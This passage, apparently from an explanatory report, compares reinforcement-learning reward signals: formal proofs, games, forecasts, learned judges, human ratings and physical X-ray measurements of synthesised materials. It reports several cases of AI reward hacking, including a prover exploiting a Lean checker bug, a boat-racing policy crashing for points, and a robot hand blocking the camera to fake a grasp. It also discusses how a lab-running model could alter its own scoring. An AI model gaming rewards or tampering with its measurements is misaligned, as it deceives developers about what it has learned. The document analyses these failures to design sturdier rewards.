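DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one of several systems that improved at proving theorems partly through reinforcement learning, has already exploited an error of this type. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites a report by the prover's developers that the seven-billion-parameter version used a vulnerability in Lean 4.9.0 to get an unearned pass from the checker. Such bugs are at least specific faults that programmers can find and fix for everyone, which is seldom true of a reward model's mistakes.

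The larger weakness is that Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what somebody meant. In November 2025, Harmonic announced that its Aristotle system had proved Erdős problem 124. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis. Without it, the result followed from a known theorem. Aristotle's proof was valid, but for an easier problem than the one people had in mind. In the discussion that Nguyễn (2025) opened as *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that the formal statement first had to be confirmed by someone who knew the problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had an expert review every statement that software had translated into Lean for its benchmark of Erdős problems.

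The same gap appears when proofs replace unit tests. Ganguly and colleagues have one agent write formal claims about a program and another try to prove or disprove them. If a claim that should hold is false, the disproof exposes the mistake. A claim that is true but weaker than intended is harder to catch, because the proof succeeds. The researchers propose using these tasks for training but have not yet done so.

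### Games and forecasts

In a game such as Go, the rules define winning, so a reward for winning matches its purpose exactly. A program can determine the winner with very little compute. The policy might still exploit a bug in that program or a weakness specific to one opponent, so a varied set of opponents is a better test than a single one.

In games, points are a less reliable reward than wins. In his talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw shows a boat-racing game in which the policy never finishes a lap because it earns more points by repeatedly crashing into a wall. Games are limited as a source of reward mainly because very little of the work people want done has a winner.

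Forecasts cover much more of the world. The policy gives a probability p that something will happen, and the event later supplies y, which is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A common reward is

r = 1 − (p − y)²

where the squared term is the Brier score. If the true probability is q, the expected reward works out as 1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q). The policy controls only p, so the best it can do is set p equal to q, its honest estimate. Exaggerating in either direction lowers the expected reward. Luck still affects every single result, since a sensible forecast of 80 per cent fails one time in five, but that error is random and averages out over many questions.

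A forecaster with no influence over the event can't alter the outcome, but an agent that can act in the world might, for example by publishing the announcement it had predicted.

The most serious weakness is that waiting for events takes days or months, so developers usually train on questions whose answers already exist. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that these questions may appear in a model's original training text. An agent that searches the web can also find the answers there. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on 2,113 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket, all of which had closed after the base model's release. To prevent leaks, their software blocked prediction-market sites, removed material dated after the forecast, and had a language model inspect each remaining search result.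 They also hid the market price, because models that can see it mostly copy it.

On 265 later questions, training reduced the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right from 0.185 to 0.128. The model also finished nearly every forecast, up from 79 per cent. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 and worse scores for three other commercial models. But answering "50 per cent" to every question would have scored 0.250, better than all five models, and the market scored 0.189. The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues chose ones on which the market was undecided. The results show that this kind of reward can teach a model to be less overconfident, but they are much weaker evidence that the model learned to predict events.

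### Learned reward models and human ratings

A learned reward model is fast, costs little to run, and can score almost anything, including an essay or a plan that no program could check. It is also the signal most likely to contain errors that a policy can exploit, because training pushes the policy towards outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on.

Rewards from more accurate judges are harder to game. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two language models that marked medical and science answers against lists of criteria. The weaker judge agreed with a panel of reference judges 76 to 82 per cent of the time, and the stronger one 92 per cent. When a policy trained on the weaker judge's scores, those scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. With the stronger judge, the two sets of scores stayed close together,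 but the panel still disagreed with 15 to 28 per cent of the points that judge newly awarded during training. The panel's judges can also be wrong, so the comparison can't reveal errors that all the judges share.

Asking people directly removes the learned estimate, but people can judge only what they can see and understand. Gao and colleagues recall an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. According to Skalse and colleagues, the robot did this by placing itself between the camera and the object.

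### What a physical measurement protects

The best argument for physical rewards is that faking the outcome is often about as hard as producing it. A policy can't change which crystals form in the furnace by attaching an explanation to its recipe, or change the material's properties by editing a file. A sample gets a high purity reading only if it scatters X-rays at the angles characteristic of the wanted compound, and the easiest way to get such a sample is usually to make the compound. For a difficult programming task, by contrast, hard-coding a few expected outputs is far easier than solving the problem.

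The argument shows that the measured outcome is real, but not that the right property was chosen. A measurement of the wrong property is no better than a proof of the wrong theorem. Skalse and colleagues mention an automated search for an electronic circuit that would generate an oscillating signal. The search instead produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Any meter would have confirmed the oscillation, but the circuit would have been useless away from those computers.

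Using a physical measurement as the reward doesn't prevent errors in how the measurement is interpreted. If the analysis software consistently overrates some wrong mixture, the policy can earn reward by making that mixture, even when every physical step is carried out honestly. Slow experiments offer some protection, since a policy that gets a few hundred furnace runs has fewer chances to find such an error than one that can test a million programs. But they slow honest learning just as much, and a model that has read about an instrument's weaknesses may not need trial and error to find them.

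Whether a model can alter how it is scored depends on what it controls. A model that only writes recipes can't reach the diffractometer's software. One that prepares the samples, operates the instrument, chooses the analysis settings and writes the log could change the reward at any of these steps without improving the material. Laboratories that want a model to run experiments from start to finish will have to give it some of this access, but they can limit the risk by keeping the final measurement and its analysis on equipment the model doesn't control.

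Finally, when the reward comes from a live measurement of an untried recipe, the model cannot look up the result because it does not exist yet. If the model copies a published recipe for a known compound, the laboratory still gets the compound. A stored measurement used as an answer key lacks this advantage, because the model may have already seen the result in a paper or database. In that case, the developer needs the same precautions as with old forecasting questions.

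People made Lean, and it is harder to game than most instruments on any question that can be expressed in it, so Zhan's contrast between "gameable" environments made by people and a durable signal from the world is too simple. Measurements are most valuable for questions that no proof or program can settle, such as whether a powder has formed, but they cost far more per answer. The table compares the signals, assuming the developer takes the ordinary precautions described above.

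| Signal | Meeting only the letter | Exploiting verifier errors | Altering the scoring path | Getting the answer in advance | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible unit tests | Easy if the tests or the task are incomplete | Easy, by special-casing the inputs | Possible if the tests run within the model's reach | Easy, since the tests contain expected outputs | Very cheap; usually seconds |
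| Hidden unit tests | Easy if the tests or the task are incomplete | Harder, but some inputs remain untested | Hard if the tests run elsewhere | Possible through leaks or published fixes | Very cheap; usually seconds |
| Formal proofs | The main weakness: the theorem may not match the intention | Rare, through bugs in the checker | Hard with a frozen theorem and a separate checker | Possible, but a copied proof is still valid | Cheap to check, often within seconds; experts must review the theorems |
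| Games with a winner | Hard, since the rules define the goal | Possible through program bugs or a weak opponent | Hard if the game runs elsewhere | Little to look up | Very cheap; usually fast |
| Forecasts | Hard if the question is well worded | Hard; luck adds random error | Hard unless the model can influence the event | The main weakness for past events; impossible for future ones | Cheap for past events; days to months for new ones |
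| Learned reward models | Easy, since they reward signs of quality | Easy, and the main weakness | Hard if the reward model runs elsewhere | Usually no single answer to find | Cheap; usually seconds |
| Human ratings | Easy if appearance and substance differ | Easy where people can't check the work | Possible if the model controls what people see | Usually no single answer to find | Expensive; minutes to days |
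| Live physical measurements | Possible if the property is a poor stand-in for the goal | Possible through systematic errors | Hard for a model that only writes recipes; easier for one that runs the laboratory | Impossible for an untried design | Expensive; often hours to days |

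## How does a measured property become a training reward?

LLZO is a ceramic made of lithium, lanthanum, zirconium and oxygen that can serve as the solid electrolyte in a battery because it conducts lithium ions. For *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?*, van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026) at the Paris company Altrove tried 30 recipes for LLZO. They obtained a purity figure for 27 of the products, ranging from 0 to 95 per cent, and none for the other three. They used the figures only to test a language model, but a training system would need the same steps to get from a recipe to a number. Each step depends on assumptions and on a judgement by a person or a program.

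| Step | What it assumes | Who or what makes the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | The text contains every setting the equipment needs | The policy, and a program that turns its text into machine instructions |
| Powder synthesis | The weights, temperatures and gases match the recipe | The robot's controls, and the staff who maintain it |
| X-ray diffraction | The scanned powder represents the whole product, and its grains point in random directions | The staff who choose the length and range of the scan |
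| Phase identification | The list of candidates includes every compound in the product | Search software with thresholds set by its developers, or an expert |
| Refinement to a weight fraction | The whole product is crystalline, and the model of each crystal is nearly right | Fitting software, then an expert or a set of rules that accepts the fit |
| Reward | The figure belongs to the right rollout and reflects what the laboratory wants | The developers who write the reward formula |

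### From recipe to diffraction pattern

The policy writes its recipe as text, which a program must convert into furnace settings. In the Altrove experiments, each recipe lists the grinding steps and the furnace stages, with a heating rate, temperature, duration and atmosphere for every stage. If the policy leaves one of these out, the program must either reject the recipe or fill in a default. A default makes the reward depend partly on a choice the policy didn't make. Omissions are likely because many of the published recipes that language models learn from are incomplete.

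The robot then weighs, grinds and heats the powders. According to a company profile by Contrary Research, Periodic Labs chose powder synthesis for its first laboratory because the method is cheap to automate and can produce a large share of solid materials. The product is often a mixture, because atoms move slowly through solids and the reaction may stop before it is complete. The mixture can contain the target, leftover starting powder and compounds that formed along the way. Each crystalline compound in it is called a phase.

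X-ray diffraction distinguishes the phases by the spacing of their atoms. Atoms in a crystal lie in evenly spaced planes, and planes a distance d apart scatter X-rays of wavelength λ strongly only at the angle θ that satisfies Bragg's law:

λ = 2d sin θ

Laboratory instruments commonly use X-rays with a wavelength of 0.154 nanometres. At that wavelength, planes 0.300 nanometres apart produce a peak at 29.8 degrees on the instrument's scale, which shows 2θ. If the spacing is 1 per cent larger, the peak moves to 29.5 degrees. A crystal has many sets of planes, so each phase produces its own series of peaks, and a mixture produces the series of all its phases overlaid.

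The peak heights can be used to estimate the amounts only if the grains point in random directions. Flat or needle-shaped grains tend to line up, which strengthens some peaks and weakens others. Glassy material produces no sharp peaks. The elements in the sample can also interfere. Cobalt, for example, glows under the X-rays from a common type of source, which raises the background and can hide weak peaks.

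### From pattern to weight fraction

Phase identification means working out which compounds produced the peaks. Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025) describe Dara, software that does this at the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley. Outside researchers had disputed the lab's earlier phase identifications. The user lists the elements that may be present, and Dara collects the known crystal structures made from them. It removes duplicates and structures that calculations suggest are too unstable to form, then picks out promising candidates with a quick comparison of peaks. Dara then builds combinations one phase at a time and refits the whole pattern after each addition. It stops when another phase would improve the fit by less than 2 per cent, or when it reaches five phases.

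The search fails if the right structure isn't on the list. Dara could not identify a family of battery materials made from lithium, manganese, titanium and oxygen because the database had no entry for them. For a compound nobody has made before, the laboratory has to supply a calculated structure, and its dimensions may be slightly wrong. *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (Yadav, Cheng and Doucet, 2026) gives an example from neutron diffraction, which works on the same principle. The database value for the spacing of copper atoms was about 1 per cent too small for the sample. This error can make the fitting software report almost no copper, although copper made up about a quarter of the material. If copper had been the target, a good recipe would have received almost no reward. The paper's software avoids this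 problem by adjusting the dimensions before the fit.

Sometimes several combinations of phases fit the same pattern. One A-Lab product contained six elements, and Dara found four combinations of three phases that matched its pattern almost equally well. All four included the same two main phases, but the third could have been silicon dioxide or any of several cobalt compounds. If one of those cobalt compounds had been the target, the reward would have depended on which combination the software ranked first.

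The last stage of the analysis, called Rietveld refinement, turns the list of phases into amounts. The software calculates the pattern that the listed phases should produce together and adjusts the calculation until it matches the measurement as closely as possible at every angle. It can change the quantity of each phase, the dimensions of its crystals, the width of the peaks and the background. Wu and Sun (2026), in *AutoXRD*, give the quantities from which the weight fractions follow. For the target phase t,

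Wₜ = Sₜ(ZMV)ₜ / Σ S(ZMV)

where S is the factor by which the software had to scale a phase's calculated pattern. Z, M and V describe the crystal's smallest repeating block: the number of formula units it contains, the mass of one unit and the volume of the block. The sum runs over all the phases in the fit.

The fractions therefore always add up to 100 per cent, even when the fit leaves something out. Suppose a product is 45 per cent target, 15 per cent another crystal and 40 per cent glass. The refinement can't measure the glass, so it gives the purity as 45/60, or 75 per cent.

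Someone must also judge whether the fit is correct. The usual measure of its quality, R_wp, adds up the differences between the calculated and measured patterns. Shin, Bridges and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* that R_wp can look good when the fit is visibly wrong and bad when the fit is physically correct, so experts inspect the plotted pattern. Shin and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning needs a single clean number, and that this kind of visual judgement, which weighs several criteria at once, can't be reduced to one.

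That objection is serious for a model trained to analyse patterns, since R_wp would make a poor reward, but less so for a model that writes recipes. The recipe model's reward can be the weight fraction, with the quality of the fit used only to decide whether to accept that figure. Wu and Sun's system automates part of that decision by rejecting any refinement step that introduces physically impossible values, worsens R_wp by more than 2 per cent of its previous value, or leaves noticeably more peaks unexplained. At Altrove, people checked every fit by hand, which is feasible for 240 samples but not for the hundreds of thousands of rollouts in a large training run.

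### How reliable is automated phase identification?

Results from 2025 and 2026 are good for simple samples and much weaker for complicated ones. *MatDiffract* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested software that compares a measured pattern with a large library of simulated ones and then refines the best matches. The table shows its results alongside those of Fei and colleagues and of Yadav and colleagues.

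| Test | Patterns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues: unheated mixtures of two or three known powders | 20 | Dara found exactly the right phases in 18 with two-minute scans and in all 20 with eight-minute scans |
| Fei and colleagues: products of solid-state reactions | 20 | Dara accounted for every peak in 15, a human expert in 16, and the commercial program Jade in 7 |
| Wang and colleagues: single minerals | 875 | First answer correct for 91.3% |
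| Wang and colleagues: mixtures of two or three phases | 40 | First answer correct for 85% with two phases and 70% with three |
| Yadav and colleagues: minerals | 291 | Their own software found the reference phase in 79.7%, and Dara in 64.3% |

Several of these figures probably overstate how well the software performs. The expert in Fei and colleagues' second test had seen Dara's suggestions, and accounting for every peak doesn't prove that the phases are right. Wang and colleagues treated experts' refinements of the mixtures as correct, so their test would not detect an error that the experts and the software shared. Their samples also consisted of well-formed crystals. Yadav and colleagues used GPT-4 both to help choose the reference answers and to judge the matches, and they counted a result as a success if any of the phases a program proposed was right.

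General-purpose language models are less dependable analysts. Wu and Sun gave ten recent models 134 diffraction tasks, some of which required running the refinement software. The models averaged 57.8 out of 100, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 81.1. They were good at judging whether to accept a finished result, but much worse at measuring how much of each phase was present and at carrying out refinements.

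For training, the size of an error matters as well as its frequency. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the weight fractions were off by an average of 1.2 percentage points with two phases and 1.8 with three. Such errors are negligible when recipes differ by tens of points. A wrong or missing phase can cause much larger errors, and so can different choices in the refinement. Yadav and colleagues used their software to analyse a sample of LK-99, a material claimed in 2023 to be a room-temperature superconductor. They estimated the LK-99 content at 55.9 per cent, compared with 41.2 per cent in the published analysis.

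One remedy is for the reward to account for uncertainty about which phases a product contains. *Probabilistic phase labeling and lattice refinement for autonomous materials research* (Chang, Ament and colleagues, 2025) presents software that gives each combination of phases a probability. If it finds a 70 per cent chance that a product is 80 per cent target and a 30 per cent chance that it contains only a lookalike, the reward could be the expected purity, 56 per cent. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (Chang, Amsler and colleagues, 2026) describes using probabilistic labels to choose real experiments on thin films, though not to train a language model. Using expected purity would still reward a policy for repeatedly producing the lookalike. A second technique, such as measuring the elements in individual grains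 with an electron microscope, can often distinguish the lookalike from the target.

Wang and colleagues' software needs about 20 seconds per pattern, and Dara's median time is 89 seconds. Many scans take longer than either, so speed is not the main obstacle.

### Design tasks and prediction tasks

Experiments like those on LLZO can provide training rewards in two ways. In design tasks, the reward is the measured purity of each new product. In prediction tasks, the model predicts the purity that recipes the laboratory has already tried will produce, and its predictions are scored against the stored results.

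The Altrove team tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a prediction task. They had tried the same 30 sets of conditions on eight oxides, and they asked the model which of two recipes for the same oxide gave the purer product. The stored measurements supplied 3,170 pairs, and the team presented each pair in both orders, which produced 6,340 judgements. Each recipe can appear in up to 29 pairs. If a policy trained on these questions in groups of eight rollouts, one purity measurement would help score up to 464 rollouts in a single pass, and thousands over several passes, without any more furnace runs.

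The model was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from preferring the hotter recipe, which it chose in 72 per cent of comparisons. Hiding what the compounds were lowered its accuracy only to 68 per cent, whereas hiding the temperatures lowered it by about 14 percentage points. A policy trained on these pairs might therefore earn most of the available reward by choosing the hotter recipe, and learn little chemistry. This preference would fail on one of the eight oxides, which formed only at low temperatures. The starting powders and their proportions were also the same in every recipe for a given oxide, so a model couldn't learn to choose better ones from these measurements.

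Stored answers can also leak. *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Synthesis Planning for Inorganic Materials* (2025) found that language models recall published trends in how people make materials well. To guard against this, the Altrove team kept seven of their eight oxides secret, including three that nobody had reported making, which protects the test as long as the data stay private.

Some records used as answer keys contain no outcome. *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (2025) describes QFANG, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write laboratory procedures. Its reward compares the steps in the model's answer with those in a recorded procedure. The reward includes no measurement of a product, so a different procedure that worked equally well could lose points.

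Phase identification can itself be a prediction task, in which the policy reads a stored pattern and names the phases. Rishabh Agarwal of Periodic Labs proposed starting with this task in a 2026 talk, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*. In his slides, he calls it an important bottleneck and "(weakly) verifiable". "Weakly" is fair because, for most reaction products, the reference answer is an earlier interpretation of the same kind of pattern. The reference answer is more reliable when the laboratory mixed known powders itself, as Fei and colleagues did.

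Design tasks avoid the problem of old answers, but Agarwal points out that a laboratory takes far longer than a reward model to return a score. If training continues during a furnace run, the policy will have changed by the time the run ends, so the reward applies to a recipe that an older version wrote. Importance sampling, a standard correction, weights the old rollout by how likely the current policy is to produce it, relative to the older version. If the current policy is half as likely as the older version to write that recipe, the rollout counts half as much. The correction becomes unreliable when the two versions differ greatly, which limits how long training can continue while waiting for a result.

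### Graded and pass/fail rewards

Suppose a policy writes eight recipes for the same compound, and the products contain 0, 0, 12, 35, 35, 60, 78 and 90 per cent of the target phase. A graded reward uses these figures directly, so the rewards have a mean of 38.75 and a standard deviation of about 32.3. A pass/fail reward gives 1 to every product that reaches a pass mark and 0 to the rest. The table shows the group-relative advantage of each recipe under three rewards.

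| Target phase in the product | Graded reward | Pass mark of 50% | Pass mark of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (two recipes) | −1.20 | −0.77 | 0 |
| 12% | −0.83 | −0.77 | 0 |
| 35% (two recipes) | −0.12 | −0.77 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.66 | +1.29 | 0 |
| 78% | +1.21 | +1.29 | 0 |
| 90% | +1.58 | +1.29 | 0 |

With a pass mark of 50 per cent, the 60 and 90 per cent products get the same reward, so the update does not favour the better recipe. It also discourages the 35 per cent recipes as strongly as the complete failures. With a pass mark of 95 per cent, every recipe scores zero and the policy learns nothing from the eight furnace runs.

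The Altrove results suggest that this would happen often. For two of the eight oxides, no recipe gave a purity above 41 per cent, so every attempt at them would have failed with a pass mark of 50 per cent. With a pass mark of 95 per cent, every attempt would have failed for at least five of the eight. A graded reward would have distinguished between recipes for all of them.

Pass marks also magnify small measurement errors near the threshold. If the pass mark is 60 per cent and the analysis measures the sixth product at 59 per cent instead of 60, the product's advantage falls from +1.29 to −0.58. Under the graded reward, the same error lowers it only from +0.66 to +0.63.

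A pass mark makes sense when a product is useless below some specification, or when the instrument can detect a phase but not measure its amount reliably. A laboratory can also combine a graded reward for purity with a bonus for meeting the specification. Even a graded purity reward can't distinguish between two recipes that produce none of the target. One may have left the starting powders untouched while the other came close to making the target, yet both score zero. Partial credit for a promising intermediate compound would separate them, but it could also teach the policy to stop at the intermediate.

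### Combining several properties

A battery electrolyte must be pure and conduct ions, and the developer must decide how much of one property can make up for a lack of the other. Suppose each is scored from 0 to 1. If the reward is the average of the two scores, a perfectly pure material that doesn't conduct earns 0.5, the same as one that scores 0.5 on both. If the developer multiplies the scores instead, the first material earns 0 and the second earns 0.25. Multiplication suits properties that are all essential, but it brings back the problem of groups in which everything scores zero. A third option is to set a minimum for one property and grade the other.

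Conductivity can vary by factors of thousands between materials, so a reward that averages its raw value with those of other properties would mostly reward conductivity. If the logarithm is taken first, each tenfold improvement in conductivity adds the same amount to the reward.

The parts of a reward can encourage unwanted behaviour even when no laboratory is involved. QFANG's reward, for example, has separate terms for the format, the type of each step and details such as quantities. Its developers warn that a badly sized penalty could make the procedures too long or too short. They also added a term to discourage the model from favouring the types of step that earn reward most easily.

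### Failed runs and controls

If a robot drops the crucible holding the 90 per cent product in the example and the developer records a zero, the best recipe's advantage falls from +1.58 to −0.99. The advantage of the two mediocre recipes, with 35 per cent of the target, rises from −0.12 to +0.27, so the update reinforces them instead. Excluding the failed run from the group avoids this. The policy then learns nothing from the lost recipe, and the other seven are compared only with each other.

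Dropping every failed run would be a mistake, however, because training would then tend to favour recipes that destroy their samples. Seven of Altrove's 240 samples had no purity figure because they fused to their crucibles, evaporated or got lost. A lost sample is no evidence about the recipe, but a recipe that is too hot can make the powder melt or evaporate, and the policy ought to learn to avoid that. If the developer drops such runs, a recipe that destroys its sample gets no penalty, while one that merely produces the wrong compound gets an advantage of −1.20.

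A sensible rule is to drop a run if the equipment failed and score it zero if the recipe caused the failure. Staff can often tell which happened from records of weights, furnace temperatures and gas flow. They should apply the rule before they see the purity, so they aren't tempted to blame the robot only for disappointing results. If the cause of a failure is unclear, it is best to repeat the run.

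Laboratories also need controls that reveal errors in measurement and analysis. A calibration standard is a sample of known composition that is measured and analysed in the same way as the other samples. Wang and colleagues mixed magnesium oxide and titanium dioxide in the ratio 3 to 7, and their software calculated 29.6 and 70.4 per cent. Yadav and colleagues got a less accurate result with a mixture of four oxides, which contained about 39 per cent cerium oxide and 25 per cent titanium dioxide. The refinement gave 43.2 and 20.8 per cent, and included a small amount of a phase that nobody had added. If one of those oxides had been the target, every reward might have had a similar error.

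A laboratory can check for a faulty furnace, which a standard made from ready-mixed powders can't detect, by including a recipe with a known result in every batch. If the product's purity suddenly drops, the equipment is the likely cause, as with the leaking seals in Google's furnace, and the rewards for the whole batch are suspect.

A blank is a measurement taken without the sample, which shows what the holder and the instrument contribute. In one of Yadav and colleagues' neutron experiments, the aluminium can that held the powder produced its own peaks. Software that didn't allow for aluminium could have mistaken these peaks for an impurity and lowered the purity figure. Shin and colleagues used a holder designed to add no background to their X-ray patterns.

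Repeats measure random variation only in the steps that are repeated. Scanning the same powder twice tests the instrument and the analysis, while making the product again from the same recipe also tests the weighing, mixing and heating. Scan length also matters. Shin and colleagues scanned one LLZO powder for between a minute and a half and four hours, and only the longest scan offered a chance of seeing a weak impurity. Repeats cannot correct a wrong crystal structure in the database, because they all use the same entry.

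## What happened when models were trained on measured outcomes?

Developers have used measured outcomes in very different ways, only some of which change the weights of the model that chose the action. The table lists the most direct use first.

| System | Source of the outcome | What the result changed |
|---|---|---|
| A robot policy from MIT | Live attempts to put a container in a bowl, scored by a person | The policy's weights |
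| Periodic Labs' diffraction models | Stored X-ray patterns, with refinement as the check | The policy's weights |
| Radical AI's alloy search | New alloys, made and measured in the company's laboratory | A separate predictor |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo Bioworks | New protein-making reactions, measured in Ginkgo's laboratory | Only the data GPT-5 read before the next round |

Of these four systems, only the robot policy trained on outcomes as they happened, and a person judged those outcomes by eye. Fedus and Cubuk founded Periodic Labs to train models on experiments that the models themselves propose, but the training the company has described so far uses patterns its laboratory had already recorded.

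### A robot that learned from 160 attempts

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot arm. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one to put a green container in a bowl. They first had an existing model, π0.5, imitate 20 demonstrations of each of nine other tasks, such as putting tape on a rack. After that, it still failed at the container task every time.

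Reinforcement learning then used 160 attempts on a real arm, in five rounds of 32. Each attempt lasted at most 30 seconds, so the arm moved for no more than 80 minutes. The reward was a person's record of whether the container ended up in the bowl. Ordinary group-relative policy optimisation raised the success rate from zero to 22 per cent, while the method Xu and colleagues propose raised it to 56 per cent after the same number of attempts.

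Xu and colleagues compared the robot's attempts in groups of four. Ordinary training is slow here because most groups contain only failures. If the robot succeeded 2 per cent of the time, only about 8 per cent of groups would contain a success, or less than one per round.

The Learning from Hindsight method makes some use of failed attempts. The untrained robot often grabbed the tape, whatever the instruction. If it put the tape in the bowl when told to do something else, it failed the assigned task, but the same attempt would have been correct for the instruction "put the tape in the bowl". A vision-language model, which can interpret video as well as text, is shown one failed attempt from a group of four and writes an instruction that fits what the arm did. It then scores all four attempts against the new instruction, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if the result is unclear.

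If the four scores are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, whereas all four were zero under the original instruction. The update makes the policy more likely to move the tape when instructed to. Xu and colleagues think this helps the policy learn which words refer to which objects, and that the policy uses this knowledge when the instruction mentions the container. The same update still includes the person's scores, which reward only the container.

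Relabelling creates a mathematical problem because the policy made the movements in response to a different instruction. Importance sampling, which also corrects for recipes written by an older version of a policy, would weight each movement by how much more or less likely it is under the new instruction. The exact version multiplies these ratios over all the steps up to that point. Small differences compound over a long attempt, and in the simulated trials the median product was about two trillionths, so most movements would have had almost no effect on training. Xu and colleagues use only the ratio for the current step, whose median was 0.94. This introduces a small bias, but training with the exact correction gave worse results than the ordinary method.

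Simulated tasks allowed more checks than the real arm did. In one, relabelling raised the robot's success rate at closing a microwave from zero to 94 per cent. Shuffling the new instructions between groups, while keeping the movements and scores the same, resulted in a final success rate of zero. Random scores also helped very little. The improvement therefore came from matching each movement to a correct description, not merely from giving the training software differences to work with. Training for longer on the same attempts did not reliably help. On average across four sets of simulated tasks, relabelling matched the best result of ordinary training with about a fifth as many attempts.

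The real-robot result is less certain. Xu and colleagues tested the policy on separate attempts after every round. Judging by their settings, each test probably had 32 attempts, which would make the final scores 18 successes against 7. Luck in the test alone is unlikely to explain that gap, but they trained each method only once on the arm, and a second run might have ended quite differently. The test also repeated the trained task, so it doesn't measure how well the robot would handle other objects.

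Xu and colleagues report no reward hacking on the robot. This is little evidence about physical rewards in general, because a person watched every attempt and 160 attempts gave the policy few chances to find a flaw in the scoring. The vision-language model is a more likely target for reward hacking. It is instructed to look for visible contact between the gripper and an object, and it is allowed to answer that nothing interesting happened. Without that option, attempts in which the robot stayed idle were wrongly counted as successes. Xu and colleagues warn that the model can still describe things that did not occur, but the 56 per cent figure is based on containers in the bowl, so a policy could not have reached it by fooling the model.

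Relabelling could also suit materials synthesis, where a failed attempt at one compound often produces another. The recipe would then be a correct answer to a request for the compound that formed, and phase identification would supply the label that Xu and colleagues had to get from a video. But a wrong identification would teach the policy a false recipe, and many of the labels would probably be for compounds that are easy to make. Relabelling also needs varied failures, because fifty recipes that all leave the starting powders unreacted would add almost nothing.

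### Periodic Labs' diffraction models

Periodic Labs began by training models to read diffraction patterns, partly to meet a need in its own laboratory. In the October 2026 podcast that 机器之心 covers, Fedus says that soon after the company set up a small laboratory, its scientists and engineers could not make sense of all the data and asked for help. Another reason, which Agarwal gave in his April talk, is that software can check an answer against the recorded pattern.

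The policy receives a diffraction pattern, searches databases of crystal structures, and predicts which phases are present, with a probability for each. Refinement then tests whether those phases explain the pattern. The reward depends on a real measurement, but the policy earns it by explaining a powder that already exists, not by designing a better one.

Refinement can also be gamed. Each extra phase gives the software more quantities to adjust, so a longer list of phases usually matches the pattern more closely, whether or not the sample contains them. Dara's stopping rule limits this problem. Agarwal described no safeguards at Periodic and reported no gaming.

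Agarwal's graphs compare the policy's average score with the score of the best of several answers to the same problem. Before reinforcement learning, the best answer scored about 63 per cent, and the average was lower. During training, the average rose to about 63 per cent, and the best score rose too. Agarwal concludes that the policy learned to solve problems it previously could not. In his slides, he claims more cautiously that training improved coverage of correct solutions under repeated sampling.

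The cautious version fits the evidence better. Suppose a policy solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts, which gives it an 8 per cent chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If training raises the rate for a single attempt to 20 per cent, that chance becomes 83 per cent. The problem would seem to have become solvable, although the policy could already solve it occasionally before training. Agarwal also did not say whether the problems in the graphs were new to the policy, which matters because a model can improve on familiar patterns by memorising them.

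For comparison, he showed the score of Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open-weight models, released the week before. Periodic's earlier training runs had passed that score fairly early, despite starting from a weaker open model. This suggests that training on the company's data improved performance on this task more than the general advances in a newer model did, at least by Periodic's own measurements.

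Agarwal said the learning curves looked much like those for mathematics and code. Most of his talk dealt with problems common to all reinforcement learning on very large models. One program generates the rollouts and another calculates the updates, and the two can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights. In his example, some probabilities differed by as much as 0.4. Training with this mismatch seems to go well until it suddenly fails.

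Part of the mismatch comes from the design of the largest models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The program that generates tokens and the one that calculates the training update may choose different sub-networks for the same token. Periodic records the choices made during generation and reuses them when it calculates the update. It also leaves out any token whose probabilities still differ widely between the two programs, usually fewer than 0.02 per cent of tokens.

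The company's computers also no longer wait for the slowest rollout. A new rollout starts as soon as another ends, and the software pauses generation only briefly to load new weights, so some rollouts begin under one version of the policy and finish under another. This is manageable when the versions are minutes apart, but Agarwal expects laboratory rewards to require software that can learn from much older rollouts and get more out of each one.

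Periodic Neon, the first model from this work, has about a trillion parameters, and its final training used at most 1,300 Nvidia H200 processors. According to 网易's *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Periodic created FrontierXRD, a set of 134 diffraction problems that even experts find hard. Neon solved 55.3 per cent of them at a little over $4 per problem. Claude Fable 5.1 solved about 40 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra also did worse than Neon. Both of those models cost around $7 per problem.

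On 134 problems, a score near 55 per cent has a standard error of about 4 points, and Neon's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is too large for chance to explain easily. But Periodic chose the problems, built the tools and ran the comparison, so an outside test would be stronger evidence than a larger lead in this one.

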